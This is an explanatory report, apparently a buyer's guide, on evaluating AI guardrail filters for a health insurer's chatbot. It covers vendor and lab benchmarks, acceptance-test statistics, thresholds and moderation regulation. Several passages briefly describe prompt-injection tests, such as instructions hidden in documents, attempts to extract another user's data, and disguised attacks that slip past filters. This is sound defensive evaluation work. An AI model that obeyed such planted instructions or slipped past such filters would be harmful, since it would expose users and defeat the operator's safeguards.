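DKnownAI Guard leads both columns, but it beats AWS on harmless items by only one. A different label on two or three borderline cases could have reversed that order. The vendor's own reviewers chose the labels, and they may well share the product developers' ideas about what counts as a threat. Li and colleagues don't report how many people labelled each item or how often they disagreed. One of the eight collections focuses on attacks specific to Chinese, which could suit a product from Beijing.

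The settings differed as well. The team counted an item as blocked by Azure if Azure's content check rated its severity above zero or its separate attack check flagged it, but counted only high-confidence detections for Lakera. Azure might have blocked fewer harmless items at a higher threshold. A lower threshold might have let Lakera catch more attacks than DKnownAI Guard, but with more false alarms. To compare the products fairly, the team would have had to try several thresholds for each or ask each vendor which one it recommends.

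The insurer can't take its false positive rate from this test. The 166 items used to measure that rate were unusually difficult because every one came from a collection of attacks, whereas most of the chatbot's members ask about claim forms. DKnownAI Guard's rate was 9.6%, far above the insurer's limit of 0.2%. If it blocked the chatbot's harmless replies at that rate, it would block about 96,000 a month. Li and colleagues also note that the items were difficult, and argue that the low scores reflect the data rather than a fault in the products. In their conclusion, though, they describe Azure's low score as a sign of a common deficiency in guardrails.

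Despite these faults, the paper gives counts, names its data and lists the blocking rule for each product. The vendor published enough for a buyer to find the weaknesses. GuardionAI's *Runtime Guardrail & LLM Security Benchmark* provides much less information. The page describes its benchmarks as independent and ranks GuardionAI's own product first, but it doesn't give the number of test items or the settings.

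GuardionAI ranks products on detecting prompt attacks by their *F1 score*, which combines precision and detection rate:

F1 = 2 × precision × detection rate ÷ (precision + detection rate)

The score is high only when both are high. Li and colleagues didn't publish F1 scores, but their counts are enough to calculate them.

| Product | F1 from Li and colleagues' counts | F1 on GuardionAI's page |
|---|---:|---:|
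| The tester's own guardrail | 97.3% | 86.33% |
| AWS guardrail | 92.2% | 10.83% |
| Azure guardrail | 89.9% | 42.98% |

Buyers who saw different columns would form completely different opinions of AWS. The tests measured somewhat different things, since GuardionAI looked only at prompt attacks and Li and colleagues also included requests for hateful or violent content. A protection left switched off could also produce a score as low as 10.83%. Without GuardionAI's settings and test items, nobody outside the company can find out what caused the low score.

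F1 also depends on the mix of harmful and harmless items. Because 84% of Li and colleagues' items were harmful, a filter that blocked everything would have scored 91.1% on their test, ahead of Azure, even though it would be useless to the insurer. A vendor that quotes an F1 score should therefore also give the numbers of harmful and harmless items in the test.

GuardionAI's page may also be out of date. It ranks language models as well as guardrails, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in 2024, and Gemini 2.5 Pro, released in 2025. If the guardrail results are equally old, they describe products that the cloud companies have since updated.

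A vendor has little reason to publish a comparison that it loses, so a buyer learns almost nothing from seeing it come first in its own test. The buyer can still use the rivals' results as a list of things to check. If DKnownAI's maker reports that AWS missed 109 attacks, the insurer can ask for those attacks and include them in its own trial.

### What independent laboratories offer

SecureIQLab, which ran F5's commissioned tests, also planned a comparison at its own expense. Its *AI Security CyberRisk Validation Methodology v1.0* (2026) lists 18 products that SecureIQLab considered, including those of F5, Google, Check Point and Palo Alto Networks. The list does not include AWS or Microsoft, so it may lack the easiest option for a buyer that uses either company's cloud.

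In 24 of the plan's 32 scenarios, the tester attacks the product or tries to provoke a failure, for instance by hiding instructions in a document or extracting another user's data. One scenario covers toxic, harmful or policy-violating content, which is probably the closest match to dangerous medication advice.

The other eight scenarios are harmless requests that resemble attacks. They include security training material about prompt injection, order numbers that look like passwords, and a company policy on harassment. Including them makes the test clearly better than one that uses only attacks. But none of the eight is a patient's question about a medicine, so even a perfect result would leave the insurer's false positive rate unknown.

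SecureIQLab installs each product with the vendor's recommended default settings, turns on all generally available protections that the test covers, and allows no special tuning. This keeps vendors from adjusting a product to suit the test, and it resembles the way many customers use these products. The insurer needs a strict rule about medicines and a lenient one about claim forms, so it will probably change the defaults. The score would then no longer apply to its filter.

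A score from this test is also different from a block rate, because SecureIQLab gives credit for keeping a record of an attack:

| What the product does | Credit |
|---|---:|
| Blocks the attack and logs it | 100% |
| Blocks it without a useful log | 75% |
| Logs it but lets it through | 25% |
| Neither blocks nor logs it | 0% |

A product that blocks 96 of 100 attacks and logs all 100 would earn 97 points before any weighting. One that blocks all 100 and logs none would earn 75. Logs help when someone investigates an injury, but they don't protect the member who reads a dangerous reply. The insurer should therefore ask for the raw counts behind the score.

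The plan describes the comparison as non-commissioned, so vendors don't pay for the test itself, but they can pay afterwards to use the results in marketing. The laboratory therefore earns more if vendors like their scores, even though it promises that participation won't influence the scores. SecureIQLab's *Methodology* web page shows a similar tension, stating that the laboratory's reports on individual products "highlight validated key vendor differentiators". The comparative report is likely to be better for finding a product's weaknesses.

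SecureIQLab shows vendors their preliminary results and gives them two weeks to dispute them. It will repeat part of a test if it confirms a configuration error, and it applies any change in scoring to every product. A vendor may withdraw only if its product is outside the test's scope or not yet generally available, or if SecureIQLab decides that publication would not serve the public interest. The results list a product withdrawn before testing as "Participant, not tested" and one withdrawn after testing as "Tested, not published". A buyer who sees the second label should ask the vendor for the unpublished scores, although the label doesn't prove that they were bad.

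SecureIQLab follows a standard from the Anti-Malware Testing Standards Organization (AMTSO), an industry body whose members include security vendors as well as laboratories. Under that standard, it attests that it gives public notice of the test, treats all products fairly and equally, and discloses its funding and any conflicts of interest. These rules cover how a test is conducted, so a laboratory could follow all of them and still use attacks that have little to do with a health insurer's chatbot.

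In a broad disclaimer at the end of the plan, SecureIQLab provides its report "as is", gives no warranty that the contents are accurate, and accepts no liability for a reader's business losses. It tells readers to assess the report for themselves before they act on it. An insurer that relied on a mistaken score would struggle to recover anything from the laboratory, so any performance promise it wants to enforce has to come from the vendor.

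Buyers may have to wait for the comparative results. AMTSO's *SecureIQLab AI Security CyberRisk Validation Methodology v1.0* (2026) gave July 20, 2026, as the publication date, but none appear to be public as of early December. On November 20, Agent Security Index's *Prompt-injection firewalls & guardrails*, an online list of 17 products, still showed "Lab: pending" next to products from AWS, Microsoft, Akamai, Cloudflare and F5. F5 had announced its SecureIQLab score eight months earlier, so the label can't mean that no laboratory has tested a product.

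NSS Labs has set up a competing programme. On the day F5 announced its 98.36%, NSS Labs (2026) wrote that nobody had yet independently validated guardrails through standardized testing. The two announcements don't quite contradict each other, because F5 had commissioned a test of one product, while NSS Labs was referring to a common standard for all such products.

That standard followed in April (NSS Labs, 2026). It covers eight areas, from prompt injection and data leaks to speed and log quality, and uses hundreds of thousands of attack variations. Vendors don't see all the test cases in advance, which makes it harder to prepare for specific ones.

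NSS Labs tests each product only on the features that its vendor publicly documents. This is fair to a small classifier marketed for only one job, but it means that two products' overall scores may come from different sets of tests. If only one product was given the agent tests, the insurer should compare the two only in the areas where both were tested.

The programme's lead partner, Keysight Technologies, sells test equipment and so gains when companies test more. A more direct conflict is that NSS Labs (2026) may have to test guardrails sold by its partners on the buyers' guide. It also invited vendors to comment on the method until mid-May. Vendors can spot technical mistakes in a draft, but they can also argue for leaving out a test they expect to fail, so it would help if NSS Labs published their comments and its replies. NSS Labs does not seem to have published any guardrail results.

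### When vendors object to a test

NSS Labs has a long history of disputes with the companies it tests. In February 2017, the security company CrowdStrike sued in federal court in Delaware to stop NSS Labs from publishing test results for CrowdStrike's Falcon software. CrowdStrike argued that NSS Labs had obtained the software in breach of its terms of use, and that the test was incomplete because some protective functions were switched off. The court refused to block publication, and NSS Labs released the results within days.

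In a 2019 settlement, NSS Labs withdrew the Falcon results and acknowledged that they were inaccurate. Buyers had been able to rely on them for two years. Anyone who decided in 2017 that CrowdStrike was simply suppressing bad news was wrong about the test. Buyers who rely on a laboratory's score should check whether the tester and the vendor agree on how the product was set up. SecureIQLab has a dispute period for such disagreements.

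In 2018 NSS Labs brought its own lawsuit against CrowdStrike, two other security companies and AMTSO. It accused them of conspiring to restrict independent testing through both AMTSO's standard and licence terms that prohibited tests. The case ended without a ruling in NSS Labs' favour. NSS Labs closed in 2020 and later returned under Vikram Phatak, its former head.

Such licence terms are much older than AI. In the early 1980s the computer scientist David DeWitt published speed tests in which Oracle's database did poorly, and Oracle then prohibited its customers from publishing benchmarks without permission. Other software companies did the same, and the industry still calls such a term a "DeWitt clause". In 2003, however, a New York court stopped Network Associates, which then made McAfee antivirus software, from using a misleadingly worded ban on publishing reviews and test results.

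A ban on publishing affects even buyers who don't plan to publish, because it leaves them fewer outside tests to read, and those that remain are more likely to have the vendor's approval. It may also prevent the insurer from showing its own trial results to a regulator, an outside consultant or another health insurer with the same filter. Before the trial starts, the insurer should check the licence for limits on testing, comparisons with rival products and sharing the results.

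NSS Labs suggests that a vendor's response to a bad test result is a good guide to how it will treat its customers. *Cyber Assessment Firm Identifies Evasion Vulnerabilities in Enterprise Firewall Products*, a collection of news items from the laboratory, describes a comparison of seven firewalls. Most blocked the majority of attacks, but a few failed when the tester disguised the attacks. The insurer can ask each vendor on its shortlist for an example of a failure that an outsider found, and the date the vendor fixed it.

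### A fuller set of figures

A recent test of another kind of security product shows what guardrail vendors could disclose. NSS Labs' *Zscaler Zero Trust Exchange Delivers Strong Threat Protection* (2026) covers a cloud service that checks employees' internet traffic. The full report is free, and the June announcement gives the exact software version and states that the laboratory used the recommended or default configuration. Zscaler's product blocked 4,807 of 4,873 malicious programs and resisted all 583 techniques for disguising an attack. It also wrongly blocked 15 of 4,098 legitimate samples, or 0.4%.

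These counts also let a reader catch a mistake that could not be found from the percentages alone. NSS Labs reports that the product blocked 311 of 317 *exploits*, which are attacks on flaws in software, a rate of 99.05%. But 311 of 317 is 98.1%. A count of 314 would give 99.05%, and it would also fit the 98.26% rate that NSS Labs gives for the least serious exploits, so 311 is probably a typing error.

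The insurer can ask every guardrail vendor for the same details: the number of harmful and harmless items, the results for each category, and the product's version and settings. The vendor should also say who chose the items and who paid for the test, which the Zscaler announcement leaves out, and supply some of the items. The insurer's nurses could read a hundred in an afternoon and judge whether they resemble the questions members ask.

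## Testing a guardrail on your own traffic

The insurer has a shortlist and the vendors' figures, but it still doesn't know how often any of these filters would miss dangerous medication advice from its own chatbot. Researchers have tested many of the same products since 2025 and found that a filter can do well on one kind of text and badly on another, which is a good reason for the insurer to run its own test.

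### What outside tests found

*Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) compared four free guardrails on the same items from six public test collections. Each collection supplied about 200 items, roughly half of them harmful. Six general-purpose language models judged the same items.

| Guardrail | Harmless items flagged | Harmful items missed |
|---|---:|---:|
| ShieldGemma 9B | 3.8% | 50.2% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 4.8% | 34.5% |
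| WildGuard 7B | 13.1% | 10.9% |
| Aegis 7B | 18.7% | 16.7% |
| Average of the general-purpose models | 32.9% | 18.2% |

ShieldGemma raises few false alarms but misses half of the harmful items. WildGuard misses far fewer but raises more than three times as many false alarms. Aegis does worse than WildGuard on both counts, so a buyer can't assume that a filter with more false alarms catches more harmful items. Some of the differences come from the test. ShieldGemma's policy covers only four types of harm, and WildGuard and Aegis were each trained on data that overlaps with one of the collections. At these rates, even WildGuard would miss 109 of the insurer's 1,000 dangerous replies a month, and the limit is 20.

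*POLY-GUARD* (Kang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 guardrails in eight fields, including finance, law and social media, but not health. It extracted more than 1,000 rules from real policies and used language models to write examples that broke or followed each rule. The table shows four of the guardrails. The social media ranges cover Instagram and X, and the finance ranges cover five policy documents.

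| Guardrail | Social media: harmful caught | Social media: harmless flagged | Finance: harmful caught | Finance: harmless flagged |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Amazon Bedrock Guardrails | 28% | 8–9% | 53% | 9–15% |
| Azure Content Safety | 13% | 2–3% | 0% | 0% |
| WildGuard | 85% | 38–39% | 77% | under 1% |
| Llama Guard 2 | 36% | 3–4% | 83% | 69–78% |

In finance, Azure's filter raised no false alarms because it flagged nothing. WildGuard wrongly flagged more than a third of the harmless social media posts but almost none of the harmless finance requests. Part of that gap probably comes from how the team created the test items. For social media, a language model made each harmful post harmless by changing as little as possible. For finance, the model wrote ordinary questions from scratch, which are much easier to recognize as harmless. Two members of the team worked for the vendor Virtue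 AI, whose guardrail was not among the 19 tested.

Results also depended on whether the guardrail saw a single request or a conversation. In computer code and security, most guardrails did better on conversations, but in finance some did far worse. The smaller version of IBM's Granite Guardian caught 84% of the harmful requests based on one policy document, but only 15% when it also saw the model's reply. The insurer wants its filter to read whole conversations, so it has to test the filter on them.

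A guardrail's developer may also have trained it on the public prompt collections that outsiders use for testing. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) tested ten publicly available guardrails on 1,300 prompts from public collections and 145 new ones. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B scored highest on the public prompts, judging 91.0% correctly, but it judged only 33.8% of the new ones correctly. A version of Granite Guardian fell only from 56.2% to 49.7%, so it did better than Qwen3Guard-8B on the new prompts.

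The scores on the new prompts have a margin of error of about eight percentage points either way. Young wrote those prompts and may have had a sense of what would fool a filter. Nobody has shown that Qwen3Guard had seen the public prompts in training, and the new ones may have been harder. But chance can't explain a fall of 57 points, and a buyer who chose by public score would have picked the filter whose score fell the most.

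Filters can block harmless text that few buyers would expect them to block. Palo Alto Networks Unit 42's *How Good Are the LLM Guardrails on the Market?* reports a test of 1,000 harmless prompts on three large, unnamed cloud platforms, with every filter at its strictest setting. The input filters wrongly blocked 1, 6 and 131 prompts. Of the 131, 95 were maths questions. An insurer's members often ask for calculations, such as what they will owe after their deductible.

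The output filters, the kind the insurer wants, did much better, wrongly blocking two replies on one platform and none on the others. Palo Alto Networks, itself a vendor, finished testing before March 10, 2025, so the platforms have probably changed since.

### From error rates to a month of replies

Suppose a filter on the shortlist catches 95% of dangerous replies and wrongly flags 2% of harmless ones. The insurer's chatbot writes a million replies a month, and an estimated 0.1% of them are dangerous. Each month the filter would produce:

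- dangerous replies caught: 1,000 × 0.95 = 950
- dangerous replies missed: 1,000 − 950 = 50
- harmless replies flagged: 999,000 × 0.02 = 19,980

Its precision would be 950 ÷ 20,930, or about 4.5%, so 21 of every 22 flagged replies would be harmless. Nurses who spent two minutes on each would need almost 700 hours a month, seven times what the insurer has allowed.

With *b* for the base rate, *d* for the detection rate and *f* for the false positive rate, the general formula, as given in *Reasoning-Enhanced Rare-Event Prediction with Balanced Outcome Correction* (2026), is:

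precision = *b* × *d* ÷ (*b* × *d* + (1 − *b*) × *f*)

The insurer has only a rough idea of its base rate. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026), a paper on defences against fraud with faked media, advises calculating precision for a range of plausible base rates. For this filter the range is wide:

| Dangerous replies | Caught | Missed | Harmless replies flagged | Precision |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
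| 0.03% | 285 | 15 | 19,994 | 1.4% |
| 0.1% | 950 | 50 | 19,980 | 4.5% |
| 0.3% | 2,850 | 150 | 19,940 | 12.5% |
| 1% | 9,500 | 500 | 19,800 | 32.4% |

When only 0.1% of replies are dangerous, precision depends mostly on the false positive rate. Catching every dangerous reply instead of 95% would raise the filter's precision only from 4.5% to 4.8%, while flagging 0.2% of harmless replies instead of 2% would raise it to 32%.

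The insurer can also send fewer replies to the filter. Suppose 5% of replies, or 50,000 a month, come from conversations that mention a medicine, a dose or a symptom, and that these include almost all the dangerous replies. If the filter checked only these, its false alarms would fall from 19,980 to about 980 and its precision would rise to roughly 49%. The actual gain would be smaller, because harmless replies about medicines are the ones the filter is most likely to flag by mistake. The insurer would also have to search the whole conversation, not only the latest reply, to select which replies to check.

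Adding checks, by contrast, increases the share of harmless replies that get flagged. Suppose the insurer runs five checks on each reply, for medication advice, personal data, hidden instructions, abuse and self-harm. If each wrongly flags 2% of harmless replies and their errors are independent, a harmless reply passes all five with probability 0.98⁵, or 90.4%. The other 9.6%, about 96,000 replies a month, get flagged. The share would be lower if the checks tended to wrongly flag the same replies. A vendor that sells a bundle of checks should therefore state the combined false positive rate for the checks the buyer switches on.

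### How many replies a test needs

Suppose the insurer tries a filter on 300 dangerous replies and it catches them all. The true miss rate could still be above zero. If it were *p*, the chance of seeing no misses in *n* independent trials would be (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% gives the highest miss rate that still fits the result:

(1 − *p*)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 1%

With 95% confidence, then, the filter misses no more than about one dangerous reply in 100. When a test finds no errors, dividing 3 by the number of trials gives the approximate upper limit on the error rate at this confidence level. Even the cloud platforms whose output filters blocked none of Palo Alto Networks Unit 42's 1,000 harmless cases could therefore have a false positive rate as high as about 0.3%, which is above the insurer's limit of 0.2%.

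The insurer accepts a miss rate of 2%, so 150 dangerous replies without a miss would be enough evidence. But a good filter would usually fail such a test. One that truly catches 99% would get through 150 replies without a miss only 22% of the time. A larger test can forgive a few misses and still give 95% confidence that the miss rate is below 2%:

| Dangerous replies in the test | Misses allowed | Chance that a 99% filter passes |
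|---:|---:|---:|
| 150 | 0 | 22% |
| 500 | 4 | 44% |
| 1,000 | 12 | 79% |

These figures hold only if the replies are independent. The insurer learns little more from fifty rewordings of the same bad answer than from one.

When harm is rare, switching the filter on and reading a sample of what it lets through is a poor substitute for collecting dangerous replies. If nurses read 3,000 passed replies and found nothing dangerous, up to one in 1,000 could still be dangerous, which is no better than having no filter. To confirm the limit of 20 misses a month this way, they would have to read about 150,000 passed replies and find nothing dangerous.

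### Collecting and labelling the replies

The insurer needs two sets of replies. The first is a random sample from at least one full month, which it uses to measure the false positive rate. This takes little time because staff only have to read the replies the filter flags. If it flags 30 of 10,000, a nurse can sort them in an hour. If staff also label every reply in part of the sample, flagged or not, the insurer gets a first estimate of the base rate.

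Dangerous replies take much longer to find. In conversations that mention a medicine, dose or symptom, about one reply in 50 is dangerous, so nurses searching only those conversations would have to read about 50,000 replies to find 1,000 examples. At half a minute each, that would take more than 400 hours. An insurer that can't spare the time could settle for 500 examples, or have pharmacists write some and report the results for real and invented replies separately. It should also read a few thousand replies from the remaining conversations, to check whether the search terms miss a whole type of bad advice.

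The insurer must not use the candidate filter to find the dangerous replies, because a test set made up only of replies the filter had caught would give the filter a detection rate of 100%.

Two nurses should label each reply separately, without seeing the filter's verdict. Suppose they read the same 1,000 replies. Both mark the same 15 as dangerous, and each marks five more that the other considers harmless. They agree on 990 replies, or 99%, but mostly because nearly everything is harmless. A measure called *Cohen's kappa* removes the agreement that chance alone would produce:

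κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Each nurse marks 2% of replies, so chance agreement is 0.02² + 0.98², or 96.08%. Kappa is therefore (0.99 − 0.9608) ÷ 0.0392, or about 0.74, where 1 means perfect agreement. The nurses disagree about 10 of the 25 replies that either of them marked, so their labels are too uncertain to show whether a filter catches 98%. A pharmacist should settle the ten cases. If one kind of reply keeps causing disputes, the insurer should make its written definition of the harm more precise and have the nurses relabel those replies.

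Label errors also affect published tests. Hu had two language models relabel 25 items from each of six collections. Overall, their labels agreed well with the originals, with kappas of 0.89 and 0.87. On the Aegis collection the kappas were only 0.68 and 0.61, although the two models' labels closely matched each other. Some of the original Aegis labels may therefore be wrong, but 25 items are too few to be sure.

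The insurer should then split the labelled replies in half at random, using one half to choose the filter's threshold and the other for the final test. If testers try six settings on the same replies and report the best score, they will overestimate the filter's performance, because some of that score is luck. The vendor should see neither half. If its engineers need examples to tune the product, the insurer can give them a separate, smaller set.

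Even a secret test set can leak if the filter runs on the vendor's servers, because the vendor may store the test replies and later train on them. The insurer can ask to run the trial on its own machines, or get a written promise that the vendor won't keep the data. If the replies contain health information, the insurer will probably need that promise anyway.

Privacy rules, or the insurer's own promises to members, may stop staff from reading conversations. *CorrectGuard* (Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman, 2026), a paper from Microsoft, proposes a second model that predicts whether each of the guardrail's verdicts is right. This model learns from public labelled data, so no person has to read the live traffic. The paper tests several versions with three free guardrails and 13 datasets, each time on a dataset the second model had not learned from. The guardrails missed 46% to 59% of harmful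 items on average. The best version of the second model for each guardrail correctly judged 79% to 84% of the verdicts.

That is good enough to pick out doubtful verdicts and send them to a stronger automated check, as Faulkner and colleagues recommend, but not to show that a filter catches 98%. The versions that gave probabilities were typically off by 20 percentage points or more on unfamiliar data, and the team advises against using the method to estimate a guardrail's overall accuracy. For an acceptance test, the insurer needs at least some conversations that people are allowed to read, perhaps from members who have agreed to it.

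### Choosing the threshold from the cost of each error

Many filters give each reply a score and flag it if the score reaches a threshold. Others offer a few fixed levels. Either way, the right setting depends on how bad a miss is compared with a wrong refusal. Hu combines the two in one formula. With *m* for the miss rate and λ for the number of wrong refusals that are as bad as one miss, it reads:

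average cost per reply = (1 − *b*) × *f* + *b* × λ × *m*

Suppose the insurer tries three settings of one filter on the first half of its labelled replies and converts the results to these monthly figures. Harm is measured in units of one wrong refusal.

| Setting | Misses | Harmless replies blocked | Cost if λ = 50 | Cost if λ = 500 | Cost if λ = 2,000 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Strict | 10 | 19,980 | 20,480 | 24,980 | 39,980 |
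| Medium | 30 | 4,995 | 6,495 | 19,995 | 64,995 |
| Lenient | 100 | 999 | 5,999 | 50,999 | 200,999 |

The best setting depends on λ, the number of wrong refusals that would be as bad as one miss. The lenient setting does the least harm if λ is below about 57, the medium one if it is between about 57 and 750, and the strict one if it is higher. Nobody can measure λ exactly, but the insurer's doctors and managers may well agree that it lies between 100 and 700, in which case the medium setting is the best choice.

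None of the three settings meets the required limits of 20 misses and 2,000 wrong blocks. The strict setting produces too many wrong blocks, the lenient one too many misses, and the medium one too many of both. The formula only finds the cheapest setting for a given filter, so the insurer would still have to look for a better filter or get senior approval to change a limit.

The comparison should include having no filter, because a filter with many false alarms can do more harm than good when the danger is rare or minor. At a base rate of 0.1% and with the error rates in Hu's test, no filter would do less harm than any of the four guardrails unless one miss were as bad as more than about 73 wrong refusals. Llama Guard 3 would do the least harm if a miss were as bad as 73 to about 350 wrong refusals, and WildGuard would above that. The insurer's own figures will differ, because many items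 in those collections are borderline cases.

Once the insurer has chosen a threshold, it should write it down and leave it alone until the final test is over.

### The acceptance test

The final test has an offline part, which uses the second half of the labelled replies, and a live part in *shadow mode*, in which the filter only logs its verdicts on real replies. The live part shows how the filter handles real load and questions that nobody thought to include in the offline test. The insurer should leave its existing protections on during the live part. If a nurse finds that a member has already read dangerous advice, someone has to call that member.

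The insurer can write its pass marks in advance:

| What to test | How | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Missed replies | 1,000 labelled dangerous replies that nobody used to set the threshold | At most 12 missed |
| Wrongly blocked replies | 10,000 fresh random replies; nurses read every flagged one | At most 12 harmless replies flagged |
| Delay | Shadow mode, busiest hour of the month | 0.3 seconds or less for 99% of replies |
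| Failure | Staff cut the connection to the filter | The reserve word rule applies after one second, and the duty engineer gets an alert |
| Logs | Staff pick 20 flagged replies and try to reconstruct each case | All 20 complete |

The first two pass marks are stricter than the insurer's limits of 2% for misses and 0.2% for false positives, because each is set to give 95% confidence that the filter meets the limit. A filter that missed 15 of 1,000 replies would have a measured detection rate of 98.5%, but its true rate could easily be below 98%. The vendor should know this before the trial, especially if the same numbers will go into the contract.

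Free software can handle much of the offline testing. In a September 2026 tutorial, Red Hat used its open-source tool EvalHub to compare two filters for prompt injection on a roughly even mix of safe and risky prompts. A pattern-matching rule caught 17% of the risky prompts, and a small trained classifier caught 82%. Both passed about 97% of the safe ones. On a laptop with no other traffic, the classifier typically took 45 milliseconds per prompt, but the slowest 5% took 294 milliseconds or more. A filter with the same delays would have almost no margin under the insurer's limit of 300 milliseconds for 99% of replies, even though its typical delay is far below that limit.

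The total number of misses can hide a weakness in one language or type of advice. If 10% of the chatbot's conversations are in Spanish, about 100 of the 1,000 dangerous replies will be in Spanish. A filter could miss 10 of those and two of the English ones and still pass. The insurer should break the misses down by language and by type of advice, and collect more examples wherever the misses cluster. Hu's test used only English, so it can't show how a filter performs in Spanish.

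A paid filter also has to beat the free classifier that the insurer set up as a baseline. Both judge the same replies, so the comparison depends on the dangerous replies that only one of them misses. Suppose the paid filter misses 12 of 1,000 dangerous replies and the free one misses 20, with eight misses in common. Then the paid filter alone misses four, and the free one alone misses 12. If the two were equally good, chance would produce a split at least this uneven about 8% of the time. The paid filter is probably better, but the insurer might want more examples before paying for it.

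### Testing again after a change

A test result applies only to the version of the filter and the kind of traffic tested. In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) tested probes, which are simple classifiers that read a language model's internal activity instead of its text. They set each probe's threshold to flag about 1% of harmless prompts, then replaced the underlying model with an updated one without changing the probe or threshold. In 11 of 18 comparisons, the false positive rate at least doubled or fell by at least half. In the worst case, it rose from 1.01% to 15.12%.

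AUROC, the usual summary score, did not change by more than 0.006 in any of the 18 comparisons. It is the probability that a random harmful item gets a higher score than a random harmless one. If an update raises every score by the same amount, the order and the AUROC stay the same, but many more harmless items reach the threshold. A vendor that checked only AUROC after an update could honestly report that nothing had changed.

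Most guardrails on the market read text, so a change to the chatbot's model wouldn't affect them in the same way. But the vendor may replace the model inside its own filter and keep the old threshold, which creates the same problem. If the insurer's false positive rate rose by the same factor as in the worst case, wrong blocks would increase from 2,000 to about 30,000 a month.

Shire and Kim also tested a repair that needs no new labels. They ran stored harmless prompts through the updated system and moved the threshold until it again flagged 1% of them. In their first nine comparisons, this brought the false positive rate back to its target. The repair doesn't test whether the filter still catches dangerous replies, so the insurer also has to keep labelled examples of those.

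Some vendors update their filters without telling customers. The insurer can detect most of these changes by storing 500 replies with the filter's verdicts (and scores, if it gives any) and running the same replies through the filter every night. This adds only 15,000 checks a month. If previously stable verdicts start to change, the insurer should ask the vendor why and repeat the acceptance test. It should also repeat the test whenever the vendor announces an update or the chatbot gets a new model.

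Traffic can change even when the software doesn't. A new weight-loss drug on the insurer's list of covered medicines could bring thousands of questions about doses that the old test set doesn't contain. The share of replies that the filter flags is easy to monitor. It should be about 0.3% if the filter performs at the limits in the requirement, and a jump to 0.6% means that either the traffic or the filter has changed. A steady share doesn't rule out a problem, because a rise in false alarms can offset a fall in correct flags. The insurer should therefore have nurses label a new sample every few months and use it to remeasure the error rates and the base rate.

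Each time it repeats the test, the insurer should replace part of the test set with recent replies and score the old and new ones separately. If the filter catches 99% of the old dangerous replies and 90% of the new ones, the vendor may have trained on the old ones, or members may be asking different questions. Either way, the insurer should use the 90% figure for planning.

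## What happened when platforms bought content moderation

The insurer's tests measure how a filter performs now, but over several years the vendor might close, a regulator might ask for error rates, or an injured person might sue. Guardrails are too new to provide much evidence about such events. Online platforms, however, have been buying similar products and services for over a decade. Much of what they buy is content moderation, which means finding and removing posts that break the law or a platform's rules. They also buy checks on their users' ages.

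### Error rates under the EU's Digital Services Act

Article 15 of the Digital Services Act, the EU's main law on online platforms, requires platforms to publish regular reports on their moderation. The European Commission says these reports must include the accuracy and error rate of automated moderation. The duty falls on the platform, whether it built the software or bought it.

In *The Missing Metrics in DSA Content Moderation Transparency*, Davy, who used to analyse moderation data at the design company Canva, calls these figures "essentially meaningless" and points out that the law doesn't require companies to report precision or recall. During its 2020 consultation, the Commission asked companies which figures they already published voluntarily, and the list in the final law looks very similar.

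Without a definition of error rate, a platform can choose a measure that makes its software look accurate. Suppose the software removes a million posts, 200,000 of them harmless, and 10,000 users appeal successfully. The platform could divide successful appeals by removals and report an error rate of 1%. The software's precision, the share of its removals that were correct, would be 80%, and nobody would know how many harmful posts it had missed.

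Davy shows how much an outsider can learn from Meta's published figures. In one quarter of late 2024, Meta's actions against nudity and sexual content roughly doubled, to 66.6 million. The number of appeals stayed level, but successful appeals more than doubled. Meta had probably removed more harmless posts, but outsiders can't estimate how many because many users never appeal. Meta could estimate this by having staff judge a random sample of removals. In 2019, experts Meta had commissioned urged it to publish precision and recall. Meta replied that ambiguous cases would complicate these figures, although it already used them internally.

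The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024) has since set a common file format and reporting periods for the reports. The first reports in the new format came out in early 2026, and the largest platforms published a second batch in August, according to the moderation vendor Checkstep. The European Commission says readers can now easily compare how many moderation decisions each platform makes. They still can't compare accuracy because, as Davy notes, the new rules didn't change how the figures are defined. Two platforms could both enter 2% in the same column but have measured different things.

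Outsiders can at least check whether a platform's disclosures agree with each other. *Trading nuance for scale* reports that researchers found X, formerly Twitter, claiming to moderate only by hand in the notices it filed about individual decisions, while its transparency reports acknowledged automated tools. *From Reports to Reality* (2025) set out to check Instagram in the same way, using its reports, its risk assessment, its audit and over 32 million moderation decisions from one month. Such checks can expose careless reporting, but they can't detect a wrong error rate if every disclosure repeats it.

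### Britain's minimum standards of accuracy

The UK chose to assess the tools themselves. Under the Online Safety Act 2023, the regulator Ofcom can order a platform to use *accredited technology* to find terrorism or child sexual abuse content. To be accredited, a tool must meet the government's *Minimum standards of accuracy in the detection of terrorism and CSEA content* (2026). The government published these standards on September 4, after Ofcom supplied a draft in May.

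Ofcom's *Minimum Standards of Accuracy in the Detection of Terrorism and CSEA Content* (May 2026 draft) requires a tool's developer to submit evidence in answer to a set of questions, but sets no maximum error rate. An assessor awards five points for robust and comprehensive evidence, one point for evidence with notable limitations, and none if the evidence is missing or appears misleading. The developer needs at least 80% of the points for its performance figures and at least 40% on each of the other objectives, such as the quality of its test data. It also needs 60% for each of four broader groups of objectives and 60% overall.

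The developer must have measured the tool's false positive rate, but no particular rate would automatically fail it. Under the draft's scoring, a developer could also give a misleading answer to one question about performance and still reach the 80% needed to pass that objective. If Ofcom asked five such questions, a developer with full marks on four and zero on the fifth would have 20 of 25 points, exactly 80%.

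Ofcom considered having someone independently test each tool, but as MLex's *UK regulator sets out standards for online child abuse, terrorism detection tools* (2026) reports, it rejected mandatory testing. The consultancy PUBLIC had estimated the costs in Ofcom's *Technology Notices Accreditation Feasibility Study* (2025):

| | Review of evidence only | With independent testing |
|---|---:|---:|
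| First year | £233,000 to £1.8 million | £1.2 million to £9.3 million |
| Each later year | £146,000 to £628,000 | £340,000 to £1.1 million |

PUBLIC expected 40 to 80 applicants, so testing would add between £12,000 and £190,000 per applicant in the first year. That doesn't seem excessive for software that might scan the messages of millions of people. The legal obstacles are harder to overcome, because a tester would need real images of child abuse, which very few organisations may lawfully hold. Testing a guardrail for medication advice doesn't require illegal material, so its buyer has less reason to accept paperwork instead of test results.

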